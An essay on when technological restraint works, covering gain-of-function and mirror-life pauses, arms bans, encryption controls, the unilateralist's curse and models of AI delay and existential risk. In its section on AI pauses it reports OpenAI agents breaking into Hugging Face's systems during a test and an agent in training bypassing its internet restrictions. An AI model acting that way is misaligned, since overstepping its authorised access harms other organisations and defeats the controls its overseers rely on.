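Gain-of-function research alters viruses and other agents in ways that can make them more dangerous, usually to learn what to prepare for. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

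The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories. It stopped funding gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. This affected 21 projects, although NIH later exempted ten. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for risky proposals. By 2019, officials had approved new flu experiments by both groups.

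A large funder can evidently stop research quickly. But the three-year pause did not settle which experiments were worth the risk, and the debate resumed after the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set permanent rules 14 months later.

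Federal agencies may no longer fund work that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as an agent that spreads more easily or resists treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers must declare in writing whether their proposals might fall under this ban. A single independent body reviews the uncertain cases, and scientists who fail to report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years.

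The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of particular organisms, whereas the new ones can apply to any biological agent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson approves of this breadth, arguing in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that no list could cover everything researchers might do. But the American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that such broad categories could stop research the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Both points are reasonable, and much will depend on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

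It is too early to judge the policy's effect. CIDRAP expects it to come into force in mid-November 2026, but agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to publish their guidance. The 2025 suspension continues in the meantime.

The policy also leaves a gap, because it does not prohibit privately funded research. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all such work. Stem cell research continued under a similar restriction. Sandberg describes how a 1996 law barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, and much of the work moved to other funders. Private funders carried on, and some states paid for the research themselves so that it would not move abroad.

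### Gene-edited babies

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some advised against them, but nobody stopped him.

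A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. By then, a third edited child had been born. China later made the practice a crime. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, but governments never agreed on one. Many countries rely on their own laws.

No further births have come to light, so the restraint has held fairly well apart from one known breach. But the work has not been permanently abandoned. Laboratories in some countries can still edit embryos for research, and in 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the procedure could be made safe. Demand has been low partly because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested instead. If editing became reliable and could do more than testing, the restraint would be much harder to maintain.

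### Weapons banned early

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to lengthen the rainy season and turn enemy supply routes to mud. A 1977 treaty, ENMOD, banned military changes to the environment that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. No country has since developed a useful weather weapon.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The cloud-seeding flights had ended five years before it, after newspapers revealed them, and armed forces were giving up a technique that Sandberg notes was limited and unreliable.

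The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers is stronger evidence, because these weapons did work. A Chinese company was advertising one at arms fairs that year, and the International Committee of the Red Cross believed that wider production was imminent. The Committee said this was the first time since 1868 that a weapon of military interest had been banned before its use on the battlefield. Governments have largely kept to the protocol, although Sandberg points out that some have partly got round it by developing lasers that dazzle people temporarily or blind sensors.

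### Encryption in the 1990s

The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export because it wanted to read the messages of criminals and foreign powers. Companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student with access to about 100 computers found one such key in eight days. At the same rate, trying every 128-bit key would take more than 10²⁴ years.

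The controls failed because a cipher is a set of instructions that anyone can copy. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators spent three years considering whether to prosecute him, then dropped the case. In 1995 his supporters published the program as a printed book, which people could legally export and scan. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

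US export controls on encryption caused some delay, since many ordinary customers outside the United States had to use weak products for years. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade ciphers, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

### The unilateralist's curse

He Jiankui acted although most scientists in his field thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such actions are likely even when everyone means well. If any one of many people can take a step alone, whoever takes it will tend to be the person who most overestimates its value.

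In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each person estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly sees a harmful action as good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong.

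| People able to act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The increase comes entirely from the number of people who can act, since nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards acting. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, who released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other landowners could have done the same but had not.

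Nuclear physicists ran into a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep quiet about experiments that pointed towards a chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published its results anyway, which helped alert German scientists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had independently seen the danger, at first told nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind and prompted Britain's bomb project.

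The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic person can block something good. A worldwide moratorium is vulnerable in both ways, since one government can block it by refusing to sign, and one laboratory can ignore it once it is signed. If each of 20 laboratories has an independent 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is only about 36%.

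Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone, for example by discussing the decision with the others or deferring to a majority. If they cannot communicate, each should require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and about 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational agents would already allow for the problem.

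A more serious objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past does not clearly support their principle. Dissenters have started many valuable changes that most people opposed at the time. The case for conformity is strongest where a mistake would be very large and irreversible, because a thousand useful dissenters could not make up for one who caused a catastrophe.

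Imperfect restraint can still be useful despite the curse. Suppose 20 laboratories are trying to develop something dangerous, each with a 5% chance of success in any year. The first success will take about a year and a half on average. If 18 laboratories stop and the other two continue at the same pace, the average wait rises to about ten years. This is a numerical version of Nielsen's argument about door locks. The argument fails if the remaining laboratories speed up, perhaps by hiring researchers from those that stopped.

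### When does restraint succeed?

Sandberg compares many attempts at restraint, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds three conditions that help:

- The technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, or its use is obvious.
- Few people want it.
- There is a single point at which someone can decide and enforce the decision.

Bans tend to fail in the opposite conditions, and none of the bans Sandberg studied was completely effective. He also finds that research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself, because scientists usually work openly and companies avoid legal trouble.

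The table applies his conditions to the cases above. The entries are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Visible equipment | Weak demand | Few decision points | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | no | no | yes | short delay, then safer methods |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | partly | partly | yes, one main funder | delay of about three years |
| Gene-edited babies | no | yes | no | delay, with one known breach |
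| Weather weapons | partly | yes | yes, a few governments | abandoned |
| Blinding lasers | no | yes | yes, a few governments | abandoned, with some redirection |
| Encryption | no | no | no | failed |

Encryption met none of the conditions and was the clearest failure. Visible equipment seems to have mattered least in these six cases, since governments gave up blinding lasers even though a soldier could carry them. It mattered far more for nuclear weapons, because their materials are hard to make. Even there, Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law. Demand was weak in both cases of abandonment. The recombinant DNA pause shows that people will briefly stop work they badly want to do if they expect to resume it.

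Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and these were chosen because they are famous. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, draws on a wider search for technologies that people delayed or gave up. He found more than people usually expect. For example, most of the 31 to 38 states that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes abandoned them, and nobody built the bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace, and because historians tend to assume that it would never have worked.

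Maas's list reached about 160 candidate cases, many of which he acknowledges need further study. The cases vary widely. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, which is not restraint. Cost helped to end work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas accepts that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. Those few are enough to disprove the claim that states always build whatever would give them an advantage, but they do not show how often restraint succeeds when people badly want a technology.

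Maas adds that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology would take a long time to develop, its reward was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also helped, he writes, if one institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each: its proteins are made from left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Scientists have asked one another to hold back unusually early in this case, before anyone can make such a bacterium.

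Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and can be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists wanted to build a whole mirror cell. Kate Adamala and John Glass began working towards one in about 2018 but later changed their minds, as they describe in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*.

In December 2024 they joined 36 other scientists in a warning in the journal *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The group could not test a mirror bacterium, so it reasoned from what biologists know about ordinary ones:

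1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium or to destroy it.
2. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check also depend on molecular shape, so they might leave it alone.
3. It would have less to eat, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and someone could engineer a mirror bacterium to use others.
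4. It might therefore survive after an escape, spread through many ecosystems and infect people, animals and plants.

The scientists concluded that they could not rule out "unprecedented and irreversible harm", as quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

This resembles exploratory engineering, but the scientists' claim was easier to defend than Drexler's because they only had to show that a disaster was plausible. The steps are still uncertain. The news site kz24.news reports in *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") that British government advisers questioned the first one, because the reversed molecules that hide a bacterium from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Immunologists can study part of this question safely by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, which are not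 alive.

Adamala and Glass call themselves passionate defenders of scientific freedom, but they want scientists to abandon research towards mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence shows that the risk is acceptable. They don't ask chemists to give up work on mirror molecules, which would provide many of the expected benefits without a living organism.

The group estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes this lead time as valuable because it lets governments prepare safeguards before they need them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to firmer action by governments. Rules for the technologies that make a mirror cell possible would need more discussion.

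Institutions have responded quickly for a technology that does not exist:

- Scientists discussed the dangers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester later that year. The US National Academies also held a workshop and published its proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, Ecoticias reports. Two American funders, the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for such work.
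- In February 2026 the World Health Organization published answers to common questions about the danger, according to Ecoticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).
- In July 2026 the US government included mirror organisms in its ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It did so in a one-line footnote.
- On 28 September 2026, kz24.news reports, specialists met again in Singapore.

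Only the American footnote is binding, and it doesn't apply to private laboratories or other countries. But the measures have had little to stop so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make a mirror bacterium.

Mirror life currently meets all of Sandberg's conditions fairly well. Making a mirror bacterium would take a large investment, mirror molecules reduce the demand for one, and few laboratories have the skills. These conditions may not last, because other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, for good reasons, and their methods would also help someone build a mirror cell. The UN's scientific advisory board found in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts, according to BBC Science Focus.

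Each additional laboratory with the ability makes the unilateralist's curse worse. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who helped write the warning, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Such agreement is realistic while only a few groups are involved. Scientists still disagree about how early in the process research should stop, and agreement will probably be easier before anyone's career or company depends on the answer.

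### Pauses in AI

AI fits the conditions much less well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, founded a new AI company the same year.

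That September, Anthropic made a more specific promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The curse explains only part of this, because in Bostrom's model everyone acts for the common good. An AI company also loses customers and influence if it stops while its rivals continue, so even companies that agree about the danger may not pause.

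The companies paused some work in the summer of 2026, after their own systems caused trouble. In July, during a security test, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company also suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

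OpenAI had to stop again in September, after an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

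These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work at short notice when it has a specific fault to fix. The August pause lasted weeks, and OpenAI intends to resume the training it paused in September once it has better safeguards, so neither pause abandoned a line of research. Each company acted alone and decided for itself when to restart, which is much easier than getting competitors to stop together.

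Proposals for a joint slowdown became more common in the same months. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

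The US government has not supported a slowdown. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports the president's position. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors. A few days earlier the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, and a wider dialogue on advanced AI. The two governments would need talks like these before they could agree on a pause, which they had not done as of early October 2026.

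By Sandberg's conditions, the main thing that makes AI easier to hold back is the equipment it needs. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and Nielsen notes that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them. The United States has used this near-monopoly since 2018 to limit China's access, and Nielsen thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. But controlling chips can delay a capability more easily than prevent it because, as Nielsen also observes, small teams can often outperform a leading AI system within a few years, with far fewer resources.

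Demand is the main reason AI would be hard to restrain. Companies can sell each improved model on the way to the systems that worry people, whereas the makers of a mirror bacterium would probably earn nothing until they had finished it. Maas wrote in 2022 that the features that had helped earlier restraint were absent or weaker in AI, and commercial pressure has grown since then. Short pauses to fix a known fault, like the one at Asilomar, still look achievable. A long halt would need an agreement among rival companies and at least two rival governments, and none of the cases above produced such an agreement for a technology that so many people were eager to buy.

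## Would slower research make the long-run future safer?

Slowing a dangerous line of research would not necessarily make humanity safer, even if rival companies and governments agreed to do it and all kept to the agreement. People would have more time to prepare for the new technology, but they would spend that time exposed to dangers that already exist.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides existential risks into two kinds. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid could strike in any year until people can deflect it. A step risk comes from a particular transition, and people face it only once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls a step risk a transition risk.

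Nuclear weapons created both kinds of risk. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was a step risk, and it ended when the first test, in 1945, did not ignite it. The danger of nuclear war is a state risk, which has lasted ever since.

If a dangerous condition carries a state risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a century, but only a 4.9% chance if it escapes the condition after 50 years. Hurrying does not reduce a step risk in this way. Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger, and having time to find the mines first would help more.

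McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats superintelligence as a step risk, one that arrives all at once. If the transition goes well, a superintelligent system that reliably serves human interests could prevent most other catastrophes. But the danger from AI may instead build up over time through a gradual loss of human control, a possibility that Growiec and Prettner (2025) also consider in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Delay would only postpone that danger, unless people used the extra years to learn how to prevent it.

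### When does a year's delay pay?

Imagine that a transition carries a 10% step risk, and that all other causes of existential catastrophe add up to 0.1% a year until it happens. After a safe transition, the other risks disappear. If b is the annual risk from other causes, t is the number of years before the transition and q is the step risk, then:

Total risk = 1 − (1 − b)^t × (1 − q)

Without delay, the total risk is 10%. Waiting a year adds about 0.09 percentage points of risk from other causes, slightly less than 0.1 because an earlier catastrophe makes no difference in the 10% of cases where the transition would have been fatal anyway. If a year of safety work cuts the step risk by 0.2 points, the total falls to about 9.9%, but if it cuts the step risk by only 0.05 points, the total rises slightly.

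For longer delays, suppose that safety work removes 5% of the remaining step risk each year.

| Delay | Step risk at the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10 years | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 30 years | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 50 years | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| 100 years | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The best delay is a little over 30 years. By then, another year of work would cut the step risk by only about 0.1 percentage points, roughly what the other risks add in that year. Binder's model has the same stopping rule, and he was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

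But if the other risks are as high as 1% a year, even the first year of delay does harm, because it removes 0.5 points of step risk and adds about 0.9 points of other risk. Ord's 2020 estimates, which are one philosopher's judgements and can't be checked, put existential risk over the next century at about one in six in total and one in ten from AI alone. That leaves roughly 7% for everything else, or a little under 0.1% a year, which would favour delay.

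McAleese guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would cut this by about one percentage point. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, so they are no reason to hurry. Risks that people create are a better reason, because if superintelligence came later, humanity might have to face engineered viruses or advanced nanotechnology without its help. McAleese concludes that delay reduces total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the other risks combined.

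The calculation depends on the assumption that a safe transition ends all other risks. If it would end only half of them, the loss from waiting would be half as large. The calculation also ties safety progress to time alone. Progress depends on how many people work on the problem and whether they have suitable systems to study, so a pause gains nothing if nobody does safety work during it.

### Slowing all research

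The case for slowing research is weakest for technology as a whole. A general slowdown delays defensive technologies as well as dangerous ones, so Paul Christiano expects it to make little difference in the long run.

Some economists argue that slower progress would raise existential risk. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would increase the danger at first but shorten this period.

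Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) develop this argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*, beginning with a model in which each year's risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose the world must pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year before it becomes safe. If that stage lasts 100 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is about 9.5%. Stopping at that stage would be the worst choice, because any constant annual risk eventually makes a catastrophe almost certain. In their example, a disaster that set the world back to 1924 might lower the annual risk, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

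Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out two limits to this result. First, it gives no reason to believe that a safe stage exists, and if the risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Second, it holds only when everything that affects risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of surviving indefinitely falls to zero.

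They then add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk. In this version, the annual risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. Suppose α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and people still consume everything they can, the risk doubles. But if they hold consumption at its old level, x halves and so does the risk. A richer society can therefore reduce risk without consuming less than before.

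Whether the risk eventually falls depends on how quickly people tire of extra consumption. If a second car matters much less to them than the first, they will put more weight on protecting their lives as they grow richer. The risk then rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The economist Clancy sees some evidence of this in rich countries, where health has taken a growing share of both spending and research.

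This argument assumes that one decision-maker controls safety policy for everyone. A commenter in a forum discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objects that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. This objection is serious because the United States and the Soviet Union both became much richer between 1950 and 1980 while their nuclear arsenals grew enormously. Growiec and Prettner also note that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk.

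Both versions of the model treat danger as a state risk. For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the effect of speed depends on how the experiments interact. Suppose humanity will carry out 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. Doing two a year instead of one leaves the total risk at about 9.5% if each experiment is as safe as before. But if people have less time to check their work, and two experiments in a year therefore carry a combined risk of 0.3%, the total rises to about 14%.

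In the newest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. They reason, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that there is a limit to how fast growth should be when faster progress makes each experiment more dangerous, but that some growth is safer than none as long as any state risk exists. This is a good argument against halting technology in general, but a much weaker one against delaying a particular technology, because delaying one field need not delay the defences that come from others.

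### Slowing one field: biology

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether a funder should try to speed up science when doing so may also help terrorists engineer viruses. He values science by its long-run effects on income and health. Leaving aside the new dangers, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

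He then assumes that at some point biology enters a more dangerous period, which faster science would bring forward. The harms of faster science would roughly cancel its benefits if the new dangers killed an extra 0.15% of the population each year, or about 12 million people at today's population. Both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected far fewer deaths on average, so ordinary pandemics are not enough to make faster science a mistake.

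The result changes if an engineered virus could end civilisation. Clancy estimates that the subject experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, if the experts are right and the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, a funder should not speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the risk to outweigh the benefits.

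The conclusion therefore depends on which group we believe and how much we value people who do not exist yet. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament's results showed that their record on short-term questions does not settle which group is right.

Clancy asks whether to spend money on accelerating science, not whether to slow it below its present speed. A funder who decides against acceleration can support something else. Delay could still help in one of his scenarios. If AI developed outside universities eventually produces good defences against viruses, slower academic biology would delay the danger without delaying the defences.

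### Slowing one field: AI

In "The A.I. Dilemma", the economist Charles Jones (2024) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. A planner chooses how long to run it. Switching it off ends both the growth and the risk, but people keep what they have gained.

Jones assumes that a year of life is initially worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the planner starts the machine. As people get richer, they have more to lose, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

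How long the planner runs the AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which each doubling of consumption is worth the same, the planner runs it for 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about 33%. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, the planner may stop after four and a half years, at a risk of about 4%. If the AI carried a 2% annual risk, the planner would never start it in either case. Economists disagree about how fast that value falls, so relying on any one of these answers would be unwise. Real developers may also be unable to switch off the risk while keeping the gains.

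Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious result. In their model, a person who weighed the benefits of transformative AI against the danger would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed the technology.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest recent case for a fairly early launch. It counts only the interests of people alive today, who can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400 years. Launching immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

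Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, his basic formula gives a best delay of about nine years. With the numbers in the table above, an initial risk of 10% that falls by 5% a year, launching at once is best under this formula, whereas the earlier calculation gave a best delay of more than 30 years.

The two answers differ because they are based on different losses. The earlier calculation included only existential catastrophes, at 0.1% a year. Bostrom counts every death, and people with 40 years left to live face a risk of about 2.5% a year. By that measure, a 30-year delay would be a disaster for most older people. But ordinary deaths do not threaten humanity's long-run future, and Bostrom acknowledges that he showed in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.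 In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to study the long-run perspective too but set it aside, perhaps permanently.

Bostrom notes that the risk in the 97% figure can also be read as the expected share of people who would die. His simple rule would therefore approve of killing 96% of humanity so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years, which few people would accept. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies to Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead*. Häggström, who is 58 and thinks AI might kill him before he is 65, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

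### Slowing only the most dangerous part

A narrower restriction loses fewer benefits, but someone has to decide where the dangerous part begins. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to change the world. A temporary separation also fits the aim of differential technological development.

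Proposals to restrict AI vary widely in scope. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says countries could ban superintelligence, and that the United States and China could agree on a treaty. He also wants an immediate ban on AI systems whose written reasoning people cannot monitor. The second ban would let companies build more capable systems, as long as people could still check how those systems reach decisions.

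Another way to narrow a restriction is to limit how widely people use a technology while they learn about it. In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to cause great damage. Different industries can adopt it at different times, and some may be unable to go back to the old technology if a disaster occurs. In their model, the best policy is to adopt it gradually. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that it is safe, so adoption can speed up.

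Their most surprising result is that it may be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster. This holds when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because faster improvement then increases the possible damage too. A single tax on all users helps but is usually not enough, since the damage differs between industries.

Acemoglu and Lensman consider only what people learn as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add what people learn by using the technology on a larger scale. This learning is risky because in their model a company cannot scale a technology back down. The regulator knows no more than the company and may know less. The regulator is also unsure how much the company cares about harm to others.

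In one model, a regulator provably gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far a company may expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. The company cares less than society about the harm, or more about the gains, so it has no reason to be too cautious. If it chooses to stay below the limit, it has probably seen bad news or wants to wait for more information, and society benefits too. Of the rules with this guarantee, this limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

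The result depends on irreversibility, because if a company could withdraw a dangerous technology without lasting harm, it could try it and see. The model also has one company and a regulator that can enforce its limit, so it leaves out foreign competitors. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for another benefit of going slowly, which is time to develop laws, vaccines or safety techniques. They assume these are harder to develop once the technology is in wide use.

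Bostrom recommends a different kind of narrow pause. He expects safety researchers to make their fastest progress once they can examine an AI system ready for use, because until then they have to guess how it will work. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore move quickly until they have such a system, then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that developers can safely keep and study the system in a laboratory. That assumption needs strong evidence after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

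### Objections to pausing AI

People who want to slow AI expect to use the extra time to do technical safety work, build institutions and learn from weaker systems. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. She pointed out that slowing AI includes milder steps than a worldwide ban, such as persuading researchers and funders not to speed it up.

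The most common objection to slowing research is that careful developers would stop and careless ones would overtake them. Suppose a careful company's system carries an 8% risk and a careless rival's carries 20%, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 9.2%. If the careful company pauses for a year, its risk falls to 6%. The overall risk then rises to 11.6% if the pause raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 40%, but falls to 8.8% if that chance rises only to 20%. A company can therefore reduce the overall risk by giving up part of a secure lead, but Bostrom thinks that any lead today is only a few months.

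Grace replies that the idea of a race is often misleading. The winner of an ordinary arms race gains an advantage, but the winner of a race to superintelligence would gain nothing if the first one would probably kill its makers too. A government that understood this would have a selfish reason to slow down. Her reply is strong only where all the rivals think the danger is high. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each company more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the circumstances. Limits on computing power could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous.

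Another worry is that progress would jump when the pause ended. If the computing power available for training doubled every year during a four-year pause, developers could then train a system with 16 times as much in a single step, without having learned from the systems in between. A slowly rising limit on training compute would avoid most of this jump. A pause would probably also reduce investment in chips, because companies would have less use for them, but better algorithms could still accumulate.

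If AI would save lives, delaying it also means more deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Superintelligence would not save all of them at once, since new treatments take time to test and distribute, but even a small share would be many lives. The counterargument is that a failed transition would kill those people and everyone else. A narrow pause can also exempt medical AI. The loss of life from delay is therefore highest for a long halt to all AI and much lower for a short delay in releasing the most powerful systems.

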